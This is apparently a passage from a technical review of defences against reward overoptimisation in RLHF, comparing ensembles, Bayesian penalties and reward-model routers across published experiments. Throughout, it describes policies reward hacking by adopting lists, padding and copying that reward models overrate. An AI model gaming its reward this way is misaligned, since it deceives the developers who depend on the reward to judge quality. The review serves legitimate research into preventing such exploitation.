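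If the errors are normal and independent of quality, this share equals the correlation between the siblings' errors, excluding any error common to all pretraining runs. With a correlation of 0.53, five siblings are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.53) = 1.6 independent models. Five models from separate runs would count as five on the same measure.

The win rates over the untuned policy agree with this. In best-of-64 on summaries, the average single reward model of the largest size reached 85.3%, the mean of five fine-tuning seeds 87.3%, and the mean of five pretraining seeds 90.0%. Conservative rules did not improve on that last figure, with the mean minus one standard deviation reaching 89.5% and the minimum 88.3% on five pretraining seeds. They did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models.

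Reinforcement learning applied more optimisation pressure. The next table gives the reference reward for summaries after training against the smallest reward models. Each column has a weaker KL penalty than the one before it, so the policy could move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
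| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Every row ends with a drop. More varied ensemble members made the drop smaller. Penalising disagreement helped at β = 0.03 but not at β = 0.01, where the policy had presumably found responses that all five members overrated.

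Eisenstein and colleagues identified several such responses by looking at the text. On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could be wrong.

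Lists appeared in 8% of both the responses that annotators preferred and those they rejected, so the data showed no simple preference for lists. The reward models apparently generalised from something else in the comparisons, several of them in the same direction. Held-out comparisons from the same source would contain few lists, so they would reveal little of this shared bias, and weights fitted to them would account for it just as poorly.

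### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with a conservative rule practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it. The variety of ensemble members cannot explain the difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles and got worse results.

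The labels are a better explanation. In the synthetic experiment, the 7-billion-parameter reference model defined quality, so if it scored long answers higher, long answers counted as better. The only errors in the labels were random flips, which affected all kinds of response alike. A flip rate of 25% turns a preference probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, which is still above one half whenever p is, so with enough data the responses can still be ranked correctly. The reward models' remaining errors came largely from fitting noise. Models trained from five seeds fit noise somewhat differently, so averaging them reduces these errors, but it does not remove errors caused by annotators' habits.

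The studies also applied optimisation pressure differently. Coste and colleagues recorded the KL distance and the reward over the course of a single run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of β. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy in mid-training may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at its KL distance, so measuring during a single run can understate the risk of overoptimisation.

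The results also depend on the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues' reference model, a larger T5, shared its training data with the ensemble. Suppose a habit such as list-writing lowers true quality by 0.5 points, but the shared training data lead both the ensemble and the evaluator to overrate it by 1 point. The evaluator then records a gain of 0.5 points. For the largest reward models on summaries, the T5 evaluator's reward kept rising as β fell to 0.01. The second judge, the general language model PaLM 2, detected more reward hacking, with win rates that declined as the KL distance grew.

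An earlier result had cast doubt on disagreement as a measure of error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested ensembles whose members shared one pretrained network and differed only in the final layer. According to the summary in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), the ensemble's predicted probabilities became better calibrated, but its uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained network was the cause, and the comparison of pretraining seeds a year later supports that explanation.

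### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models need about five times the memory and computing of one. Ahmed and colleagues returned to the shared network, but trained it together with three separate final layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the reference model 6.7 billion. In PPO, the three-headed model reached about the same reference reward as three complete reward models under the same minimum rule, and both avoided the decline seen with ordinary PPO. However, the heads all use the same features, so any error in those features affects all three. The experiment used a synthetic reference model and an instruction dataset, conditions in which Coste and colleagues' ensembles had also done well.

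Averaging the reward models' parameters instead of their scores also saves computation, because only one network has to be run. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged up to ten reward models for summarisation. A policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model, as judged by the larger language model that had supplied the preference labels. The reward from a separate control model still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak reward. The comparison with score averaging is weak because Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, citing the computation required.

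In their simplified theory, each training run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability p. Averaging many models' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, whereas averaging the models' parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because the feature must be present both in the layer that detects it and in the layer that scores it. Parameter averaging therefore reduces the weight of a quirk that one run in five learns to 0.04, compared with 0.2 under score averaging, but a quirk that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods.

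Merging also discards the separate scores, which rules out both a disagreement penalty and weights on individual scores. The experiment gives another reason for caution about fitting such weights, because of the two best single reward models, the one with lower accuracy on out-of-distribution comparisons gave better results in one of the best-of-n tests.

### Bayesian uncertainty inside one reward model

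An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the spread between its models' scores, whereas a Bayesian treatment of a single reward model estimates it from how far the score could change while the model's parameters still fitted the training data. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior distribution of the parameters with a normal distribution centred on their trained values.

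To keep the calculation manageable, they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The posterior covers only these added parameters. Its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at the trained values, so parameters that the data pin down firmly have little variance. If g(x, y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters, the variance of the score is approximately

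Λ(x, y) = g(x, y)ᵀ Σ g(x, y)

A response gets a large Λ when its score depends on combinations of parameters that the comparisons left uncertain. The penalised reward is r − kΛ or r − k√Λ, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using a 70-million-parameter reward model and the same 7-billion-parameter reference model as Coste and colleagues. Without a penalty, the single model's reference reward fell at high n, and the Laplace penalty reduced this decline. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding a Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved results further. They present these results as curves, without a table of effect sizes. In their conclusion, they extend the claim to reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

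The gain from combining the two methods makes sense because they measure different things. Five reward models may agree on an unusual response even though each is extrapolating. The spread between them is then small, but the Laplace variance can be large. But the Laplace variance also depends on the chosen features and prior. If the annotators consistently favoured a bad habit, the parameters that encode it are well determined, so Λ is small.

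### Defences from 2026 and how they compare with ensembles

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses a prior to change the score instead of subtracting a penalty. The reward is Σ θ_i(x, y) · φ_i, where θ_i measures how strongly a response shows feature i and φ_i is that feature's weight for all prompts. Both must be non-negative, and their priors favour values near zero, so the model has to explain preferences with few features. The table compares this model's accuracy on held-out comparisons with that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and an ensemble, all trained on 40,000 comparisons.

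| Base model and test | Ordinary | Ensemble | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, same source as training data | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, same source as training data | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

The ensemble added between 0.6 and 2.1 points, and the non-negative model added between 2.7 and 8.0. The non-negative model also relied less on length. On a test where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model. All members of an ensemble can share a bias like this, so a better prior on each member may achieve more than averaging.

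These are accuracies on fixed responses, though. The paper's reinforcement-learning test does not include an ensemble of seeds as a baseline, and its human evaluation of 50 pairs compares the tuned policy only with the model it started from.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did test an ensemble in reinforcement learning, against a method that needs only one reward model. Their training algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage A_j, its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction. The method asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

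Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Here h_j is the vector of features that the final layer receives for response j, and h̄ is the average of these vectors over the group. The algorithm then multiplies A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j. For example, suppose ε = 0.2 and two responses are each at a distance of 4 from the average features. If the first has an advantage of 2, its Δ is 0.5 and its advantage shrinks to 1.2. If the second has an advantage of 0.4, its Δ is 0.1 and its advantage becomes −0.4, so the algorithm discourages that response instead of encouraging it.

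This is close to a Laplace penalty with a very simple posterior. If the final layer's parameters had independent errors with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of A_j would be s‖h_j − h̄‖, and Δ_j/s would be the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero. The free constant C(x) cancels because both A_j and h_j − h̄ are differences within one prompt. The correction also raises small negative advantages towards zero, as a posterior mean would, whereas a variance penalty lowers every uncertain score.

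The table gives the percentage of responses judged better than a human-written reference. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies on summaries and the smaller one on instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano for the others. The ensemble consisted of three reward models with a variance penalty.

| Task and policy | Before training | No defence | Penalised ensemble | Sign-based method |
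|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The penalised ensemble did worse than no defence in all four tests on summaries. It helped on instructions, where training without a defence made the policy worse and training with the ensemble left it about as good as before. The instructions come from AlpacaFarm, the dataset Coste and colleagues used, so their finding partly holds on the original data but does not extend to summaries.

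Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble smaller members to keep the total size comparable, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with ensembles in studies that add models without shrinking them. The ensemble still did poorly with larger members in the one case they checked, summaries with Pythia 1B. Four of the ensemble's six results come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the reference win rate, which a developer would not have.

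With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the sign-based method's reference reward collapsed too. The method would also treat a strong preference for a bad habit as reliable, because such a preference gives a large Δ.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum rule to policies. They divide the preference data into separate parts, train one DPO-type policy on each, and generate responses with probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. Leaving out that correction, suppose two policies give three responses these probabilities:

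| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Minimum, rescaled to sum to one | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The combination favours b, which neither policy ranks first. The minima sum to 0.5, so a sampler that draws from one policy and rejects the excess needs two draws per response on average. It needs more draws on prompts where the policies disagree more.

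For a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that their method needs data covering only the responses of a good policy, while ordinary DPO needs coverage of every policy it might drift towards. They report improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but DPO has no added defence against overoptimisation, so the comparison does not show that their ensemble beats other ensembles. Training each policy on separate data makes the policies' sampling errors independent. Coste and colleagues rejected this option for reward models because training on less data makes each member worse. Splitting the data also does not remove a habit that annotators share, since it will be present in every part.

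### A variance penalty already adapts to the input

A fixed ensemble uses the same rule everywhere, but with a penalty the influence of each member changes from one response to the next. Because Σ (r_k − m)² = Σ (r_k − m) · r_k, the mean minus a variance penalty is exactly a weighted sum of the scores:

m − λ · (1/K) Σ (r_k − m)² = Σ w̃_k · r_k, with w̃_k = (1/K) · [1 − λ(r_k − m)]

The weights sum to one, and a member's weight falls as its score rises above the mean. For scores of 9, 2 and 5 with λ = 0.5, the weights are −0.28, 0.89 and 0.39, which gives the penalised reward of 1.22. A member more than 1/λ points above the mean gets a negative weight, so the penalised reward can drop below every member's score. Taking the minimum is an extreme version that gives all the weight to the lowest score.

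Prompt-conditioned weights cannot do this, since they must be the same for every response to a prompt. A penalty depends on how the members score this particular response, whereas the weights reflect how reliable each member has been on this kind of prompt. In best-of-n, the penalised mean can select a different response from the mean only if the members disagree more about some responses to the prompt than about others.

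The penalty's weakness is that it discounts any unusually high score, even a correct one. Suppose the 9 comes from a mathematics specialist that recognises a correct but unfamiliar proof, and the 2 and the 5 come from members that do not. The penalised ensemble would then rank a dull response with three scores of 5 above the proof. Weights that favour the specialist on mathematics would correct this ranking. But if the proof were flawed and the specialist had scored it 9 by mistake, those weights would favour the flawed proof, and the penalty would give the better ranking. Neither method helps against an error that all the members share.

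### Adding a penalty to prompt-conditioned weights

The law of total variance shows how to combine the two. Suppose, as in Bayesian model averaging, that exactly one reward model is right about a prompt, and that it is model k with probability w_k(x). If model k is right, quality has mean r_k and variance v_k, where v_k might come from a Laplace approximation. The average of quality squared is Σ w_k(v_k + r_k²), and subtracting the square of the overall mean R = Σ w_k r_k leaves

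Var(quality) = Σ w_k v_k + Σ w_k (r_k − R)²

The first term is uncertainty within the models and the second is disagreement between them. The penalised reward is then

S(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · [Σ w_k(x) · v_k(x, y) + Σ w_k(x) · (r_k(x, y) − R(x, y))²]

Coste and colleagues' penalty is the special case with equal weights and no first term. Yang and colleagues penalise only uncertainty within the models. They treat the members as independent estimates of the same quantity, so their variance-based penalty uses Σ v_k/K². With five members and v_k = 1, this is 0.2. The law of total variance gives 1, because uncertainty about which single model is right does not reduce that model's error.

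The disagreement term compares scores across models, so a developer using Bradley–Terry reward models must first centre each model's scores for each prompt and put them on a common scale, as described earlier. The variances v_k should then be those of the centred scores. In the Laplace approximation, this means subtracting the average gradient from g(x, y).

Confident weights also remove the disagreement penalty, which is a less obvious difficulty. Suppose reward model A scores a response 7 and reward model B scores it 3, while both score another response 5. Assume λ = 0.5 and no uncertainty within either model.

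| Weight on A | Weighted mean | Disagreement | Penalised reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | rival |
| 0.7 | 5.80 | 3.36 | 4.12 | rival |
| 0.9 | 6.60 | 1.44 | 5.88 | A's favourite |
| 0.99 | 6.96 | 0.16 | 6.88 | A's favourite |

This is reasonable if the weights are correct probabilities, because B's disagreement should count for little on a prompt where B is almost certainly wrong. But a weight based on A's accuracy on ordinary responses can be far too high for a response that the policy learned to write because A overrates it, as in the earlier example of the false proof. Posterior weights are especially prone to this error because they approach zero or one as data accumulate.

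One remedy is to measure disagreement with equal weights while keeping w_k(x) in the mean. The penalty in the example is then 2 in every row, and the rival always wins, though only by 0.04 when the weight on A is 0.99. The drawback is that a model with no competence on a topic regains influence there, because its random low scores count as disagreement. Alternatively, the developer can rely on the first term, Σ w_k v_k, which does not vanish when one model has all the weight. With v_k = 3 for both models on the disputed response and 0 on the rival, a weight of 0.9 on A gives 6.60 − 0.5 × (3 + 1.44) = 4.38, and the rival wins again. This works only if v_k rises for the responses that the policy learns to exploit.

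Bayesian reasoning does not determine λ, because under a correct posterior the mean alone is the best guide to expected quality. A penalty guards against errors in the weights or variances. Developers therefore have to tune its strength against outside evidence, and a comparison is fair only if the fixed ensemble gets the same tuning. The fair test outlined earlier needs four versions: fixed or prompt-conditioned weights, each with and without a disagreement penalty. If prompt-conditioned weights beat only the unpenalised mean, they may have done no more than a disagreement penalty would, so some experiments with routers include a penalised ensemble as a baseline.

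## Training experiments: choosing one reward model per input

LASeR and BayesianRouter provide the closest trained comparisons with fixed ensembles. Both methods select one reward model at a time instead of averaging scores, which saves computation but loses the cancellation of independent errors. If four reward models have equal error variance σ² and an error correlation of 0.6, the mean of their scores has an error variance of 0.7σ². To match that mean, a router has to pick models whose error variance on the inputs they score is 30% below σ².

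### A bandit that learns from the training loss

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem. In such a problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between the machine that looks best so far and others that might prove better. In LASeR, each machine is a reward model. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt, the selected reward model scores them, and ten pairs of responses become training data for DPO. The bandit then receives its own reward, which depends on how the training step went.

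The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, predicts payouts from a vector c that describes the context. It selects the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c), where θ_k = A_k⁻¹b_k

The first term is the predicted bandit reward. The second is a bonus, scaled by α, for reward models that the algorithm has rarely tried in similar contexts. After each step, the algorithm adds ccᵀ to the selected model's A_k and the bandit reward times c to its b_k.

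For example, suppose c = 1 throughout and each reward model starts with A = 1 and b = 0. After three payouts of 0.6, a model has A = 4 and b = 1.8, so its predicted payout is 0.45 and its bonus is 0.5α. An untried model has a predicted payout of 0 and a bonus of α. With α = 1, the untried model is chosen because its total is 1.00, compared with 0.95 for the other model.

In the main experiments, LASeR chose one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts, although the paper's abstract describes a choice for each instance. The context c was the average of the policy's embeddings of those prompts. A batch size of one gave similar results but made training much slower. For WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues filled each batch with prompts from a single category, such as coding or creative writing. For the reasoning tasks, they shuffled the prompts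 of one dataset, so the average embedding probably changed little from batch to batch.

The payout is the negative training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the policy clearly favours the responses that the reward model preferred. The payout does not depend on human labels.

### What LASeR gained

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks (StrategyQA, GSM8K and MMLU) and how often GPT-4o preferred LASeR's responses on WildChat, after correcting for length.

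| Method | Reasoning accuracy | LASeR's win rate against it on WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32% | |
| Zephyr only (highest on the leaderboard) | 74.87% | 56.34% |
| Qwen only | 75.13% | 63.47% |
| Eurus only | 72.84% | 59.02% |
| OLMo only | 71.62% | 66.72% |
| Random model for each batch | 74.74% | 78.33% |
| Each model in turn | 74.95% | 71.45% |
| Mean of all four scores | 73.65% | 72.69% |
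| Weighted mean, weights updated during training | 74.05% | 67.88% |

LASeR beat the mean of the four reward models' scores by 2.67 points on reasoning, but the mean was a weak baseline. Picking a reward model at random did 1.09 points better than averaging all four. The scores were the log probabilities that four chat models gave to each response. Nguyen and colleagues did not put them on a common scale, so the models whose scores varied most had the most influence on the mean. Another ensemble avoided this problem by training only on the pairs whose order the reward models agreed on most. It reached 75.41%, 0.91 points below LASeR.

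Five repeated runs confirmed a lead over this agreement ensemble on StrategyQA (1.8 points) and GSM8K (1.3 points). The lead on MMLU was 0.25 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

LASeR's 72.69% win rate over the mean on WildChat also looks less impressive beside its 56.34% win rate over Zephyr alone. LASeR beat random selection by more than it beat any single reward model, so changing reward models without regard to the prompt may do harm on varied tasks.

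The reasoning results do not show that using the prompt to choose a reward model helped. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the context, and its average accuracy was 76.39%, practically the same as LinUCB's 76.32%. A neural-network bandit that used the context reached 76.83%. Most of LASeR's gain on these tasks therefore seems to come from learning which reward models work well for a whole dataset. On WildChat, however, LASeR's selections varied by category. It used Qwen for about half of the mathematics prompts and much less for creative writing, in line with Qwen's strengths on the leaderboard.

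Another test casts doubt on the idea that LASeR works by finding the most accurate reward model. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss-based signal that LASeR uses to choose reward models with the accuracy of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, judged against the correct answers. Average accuracy fell to 73.87%, lower than with random selection. The new signal may be too coarse, because it is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong. Another possible explanation is that LASeR benefits from labels that are easy for the policy to learn, whether or not they are correct.

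When the researchers added independent noise to the reward models' scores on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points when each model was used in turn. They did not add an error common to all the models. They acknowledge that, for each input, LASeR needs at least one reward model whose scores correlate positively with human judgement.

A best-of-n version selected reward models without training the policy. On questions about a single long document, it scored 37.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 34.51 for the mean and 35.79 for the agreement ensemble. With 30 responses per prompt, the KL distance is at most 2.43 nats, so this tests only light optimisation.

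### BayesianRouter's offline stage

LASeR starts with no knowledge of which reward model suits which prompt. BayesianRouter, the method of Wu and Lu, first learns this from labelled comparisons and then selects a reward model for each pair of responses. A language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt with one response as a vector e and the prompt with the other response as e′. A small network then turns these into a description of the pair:

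h = MLP([e + e′; |e − e′|])

Swapping the two responses leaves h unchanged, so the router cannot use h to predict which response is better. It can only learn which reward models tend to rank this kind of pair correctly.

The router's choice depends on the pair, so it can send pairs from the same prompt to different reward models and produce contradictory labels. Suppose one reward model ranks three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them c, a, b. If the router sends the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) to the first model and (a, c) to the second, the resulting labels place a above b, b above c and c above a. Weights that depend only on the prompt avoid such cycles because each response gets a single score.

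For the offline stage, Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded which models chose the preferred response. Two output heads learned from these records. The main head gives each reward model a vector E_k and a score s_k = h·E_k. Whenever model k was right about a pair and model j was wrong, its loss is

−log σ(s_k − s_j)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward models as the competitors. It uses only the pairs on which the reward models disagree. The second head uses all pairs and predicts separately whether each reward model is right. It is there to improve h, and the router does not use it afterwards. Without this head, accuracy on pairs from a different source drops from 87.92% to 87.34%.

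### Posterior updates and Thompson sampling

During policy training, BayesianRouter treats the usefulness of reward model k as r = θ_k·h + noise, where the noise has variance σ². It represents uncertainty about θ_k as a normal distribution with mean m_k and covariance matrix V_k. For each pair of responses, it draws one θ_k from each model's distribution and selects the reward model with the highest θ_k·h. This method, called Thompson sampling, selects each model with the probability that it is the most useful one, given the data so far.

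After a batch, the router updates each model using the pairs i that the model labelled and the rewards r_i that it received for them:

V_new = (V⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ h_i h_iᵀ)⁻¹

m_new = V_new · (V⁻¹m + (1/σ²) Σ r_i h_i)

The offline vectors E_k serve as the initial means m_k. Wu and Lu set the initial variance to 0.02 and the noise variance to 1.

Consider one dimension, with h = 1 and initial means of 0.8 for reward model A and 0.6 for B. The difference between two random draws has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.2, so the router selects A 84% of the time. Suppose it selects A and the reward is 0.2. Then

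V_new = 1/(1/0.02 + 1) = 1/51 = 0.0196

m_new = (0.8/0.02 + 0.2)/51 = 40.2/51 = 0.788

B's distribution does not change, and the probability of selecting A for the next such pair falls to 83%. In this example the offline knowledge counts as much as 50 observations. A training batch has 64 pairs, so the online rewards could quickly outweigh the offline knowledge.

Thompson sampling resembles weighting the reward models. If the router selects model k with probability p_k, the expected DPO loss on a pair equals the average of the losses under each model's label, weighted by p_k. Over many similar pairs, the policy therefore trains on a weighted mixture of the models' labels. However, p_k is the probability that model k earns the highest reward from the router's signal, not the probability that it labels quality correctly.

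Using the offline vectors as initial means also creates a scale problem. The offline loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every E_k would not change it, but the online rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the offline scores are 3 for A and 2 for B, again with h = 1. The router then sends almost every pair to A. If A earns 0.9 on all 64 pairs in a batch, its mean falls to (150 + 57.6)/114 = 1.82, below B's 2, and the router switches to B even though A's rewards were near the maximum. With offline scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which fit the offline data equally well, A's mean would rise to 0.72 and the router would hardly ever try B.

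In practice the problem may be milder, since training from small initial values tends to keep the average offline score near zero. Wu and Lu found that starting from the offline vectors worked better than converting each router's outputs to probabilities and adding them, with scores of 63.23% and 61.12% respectively on AlpacaEval-2.

### BayesianRouter against the ensembles

Wu and Lu trained a version of Llama 3 by online DPO with four reward models, the smallest of which had 0.6 billion parameters. The first three columns below give win rates against the untuned policy, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two give accuracy. The best single model is chosen separately for each column.

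| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Vote weighted by agreement | 61.74 | 56.25 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
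| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter came first on all five benchmarks, but its leads over the best single model are small. On AlpacaEval-2, it leads by 1.37 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a win rate on 805 prompts. It leads by 15 questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and 10 out of 2,809 on MMLU. The first three benchmarks also test the same trained policy, so leading on all three is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

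The ICLR 2026 version has the same main table as the October 2025 preprint, without repeated runs or error bars. It adds a test of the offline stage, run three times, in which a more flexible, non-linear head raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Another new test replaced the normal posterior with ten separately updated models, which did slightly worse on GSM8K (74.15% against 74.37%). Neither test shows how much the main results would vary between training runs.

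The majority vote scored below the best single model on every benchmark, probably because it gave full weight to a weak member that reached only 56.02% on AlpacaEval-2. Constant weights fitted to labelled data could have reduced that member's influence, but Wu and Lu did not fit any to the 50,402 labelled pairs that BayesianRouter had to learn from. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from varying the choice by input.

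Their other ensemble baseline modifies the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested. It keeps the majority's label and multiplies each pair's contribution to training by the share of models that agree, which is 1, 0.75 or 0.5 with four reward models. Unlike the original penalty, this version cannot change which response wins. It can only make the policy learn more slowly from disputed pairs.

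*RLAR* (2026) also found that averaging reward models worked less well than selecting one. In its method, a language model agent picks a reward model based on the query, the candidate responses and descriptions of the available models. Averaging the raw outputs of the top k reward models gave worse results as k grew towards 50. This is evidence against adding weaker models with equal weights and no common scale, but it does not rule out an average with well-chosen weights.

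LASeR outperformed each reward model used alone in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, but did worse than the best one on all five benchmarks in Wu and Lu's. Wu and Lu report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. The two studies also used different reward models, so it is unclear how far either result would carry over to another set.

### Accuracy of the selected labels

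Wu and Lu tested the offline router more directly by measuring how often the reward model it selects prefers the right response. They used 1,723 new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of the router's training data, and 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2.

| Test pairs | Router | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 90.31% | 83.17% | 81.43% |
| RewardBench 2, all | 87.92% | 85.64% | 87.65% |
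| Factuality | 84.85% | 77.74% | 84.33% |
| Precise instructions | 65.60% | 67.73% | 70.92% |
| Mathematics | 86.83% | 85.75% | 90.05% |
| Safety | 96.20% | 96.50% | 97.60% |
| Staying on topic | 92.07% | 90.85% | 95.73% |

The router beat the best single model by 8.88 points on data similar to its training data, but by only 0.27 points, or about eight pairs, on RewardBench 2. Some of what the router learned must have been specific to its training data, possibly including the habits of the annotators who labelled it.

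The rows for separate domains show that always using the best reward model for each domain would have beaten the router in four of the five. This simpler method requires labelled pairs from each domain to identify the best model, but it needs no encoder and only one choice per domain. The reward models had different strengths, which the router only partly exploited. On mathematics, for example, it closed 64% of the gap between the best model overall (81.18%) and the best on mathematics (90.05%).

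Both tests exclude pairs on which all four reward models chose the wrong response. Wu and Lu did this so that a perfect router would score 100%, but it means the tests cannot show any protection against errors that all four models share. If such pairs made up 10% of all pairs, accuracy on the full set would be 0.9 × 87.92% = 79.1% for the router and 77.1% for the majority vote.

Wu and Lu also tested the online stage with known labels. They replayed the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs as if the policy had just generated them, used the router to select a reward model for each, and trained the policy on the resulting labels. The complete method labelled 88.23% of pairs correctly. Without online updates, it labelled 87.92% correctly, or about nine fewer pairs. Without the offline stage, accuracy was 85.68%, compared with 85.64% for majority vote and 84.48% for random selection.

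The complete method had the most accurate labels and the best scores on all five benchmarks in this experiment, which is evidence that better labels contributed to the policy's results. But nearly all of the accuracy came from the offline stage. The responses were also fixed in advance, so the policy could not write new ones that exploited the reward models.

### What the online reward measures

BayesianRouter, like LASeR, rewards a reward model when the DPO loss on its label is low. Let g be the policy's margin in favour of the first response, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The loss is −log σ(g) if the reward model ranks the first response higher, and −log σ(−g) if it ranks the second higher. The second loss minus the first is g.

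With g = 2, for example, a reward model that agrees with the policy produces a loss of 0.13, and one that disagrees produces a loss of 2.13. The calculation does not use the true quality of the responses. At the start of training, when the policy is identical to the reference policy, g is zero and every label has a loss of log 2, so the signal contains no information.

BayesianRouter subtracts each pair's loss from the batch average before rescaling, so the selected model can get a high reward simply because the pair is easy. In another version, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on every pair and gave the selected one a reward of 1 if its loss was no higher than the models' average, and 0 otherwise. Since only two losses are possible for each pair, the reward is 1 exactly when the selected model agrees with the policy or all the models agree with one another. Without the offline stage,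 this version labelled 87.72% of the replayed pairs correctly, against 85.68% for the standard reward. Agreement with the policy can therefore be a useful guide on ordinary responses, when most of the labels that trained the policy were right.

Overoptimisation undermines that guide. Suppose reward model A overrates padded answers and the policy has learned from A to write them. The policy's loss on A's labels is then low, so the router earns a high reward for choosing A. It earns a low reward for choosing reward model B, which correctly scores padded answers lower. The router therefore sends more pairs to A, and the policy learns to pad more.

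The published version gives two arguments for the signal. First, a poor reward model that overrates the policy's responses can keep its loss low only on a narrow range of responses. Thompson sampling also selects other reward models, whose labels move the policy away from that range, so the poor model's loss should rise. Second, good reward models give consistent labels, which the policy can learn with a lower loss.

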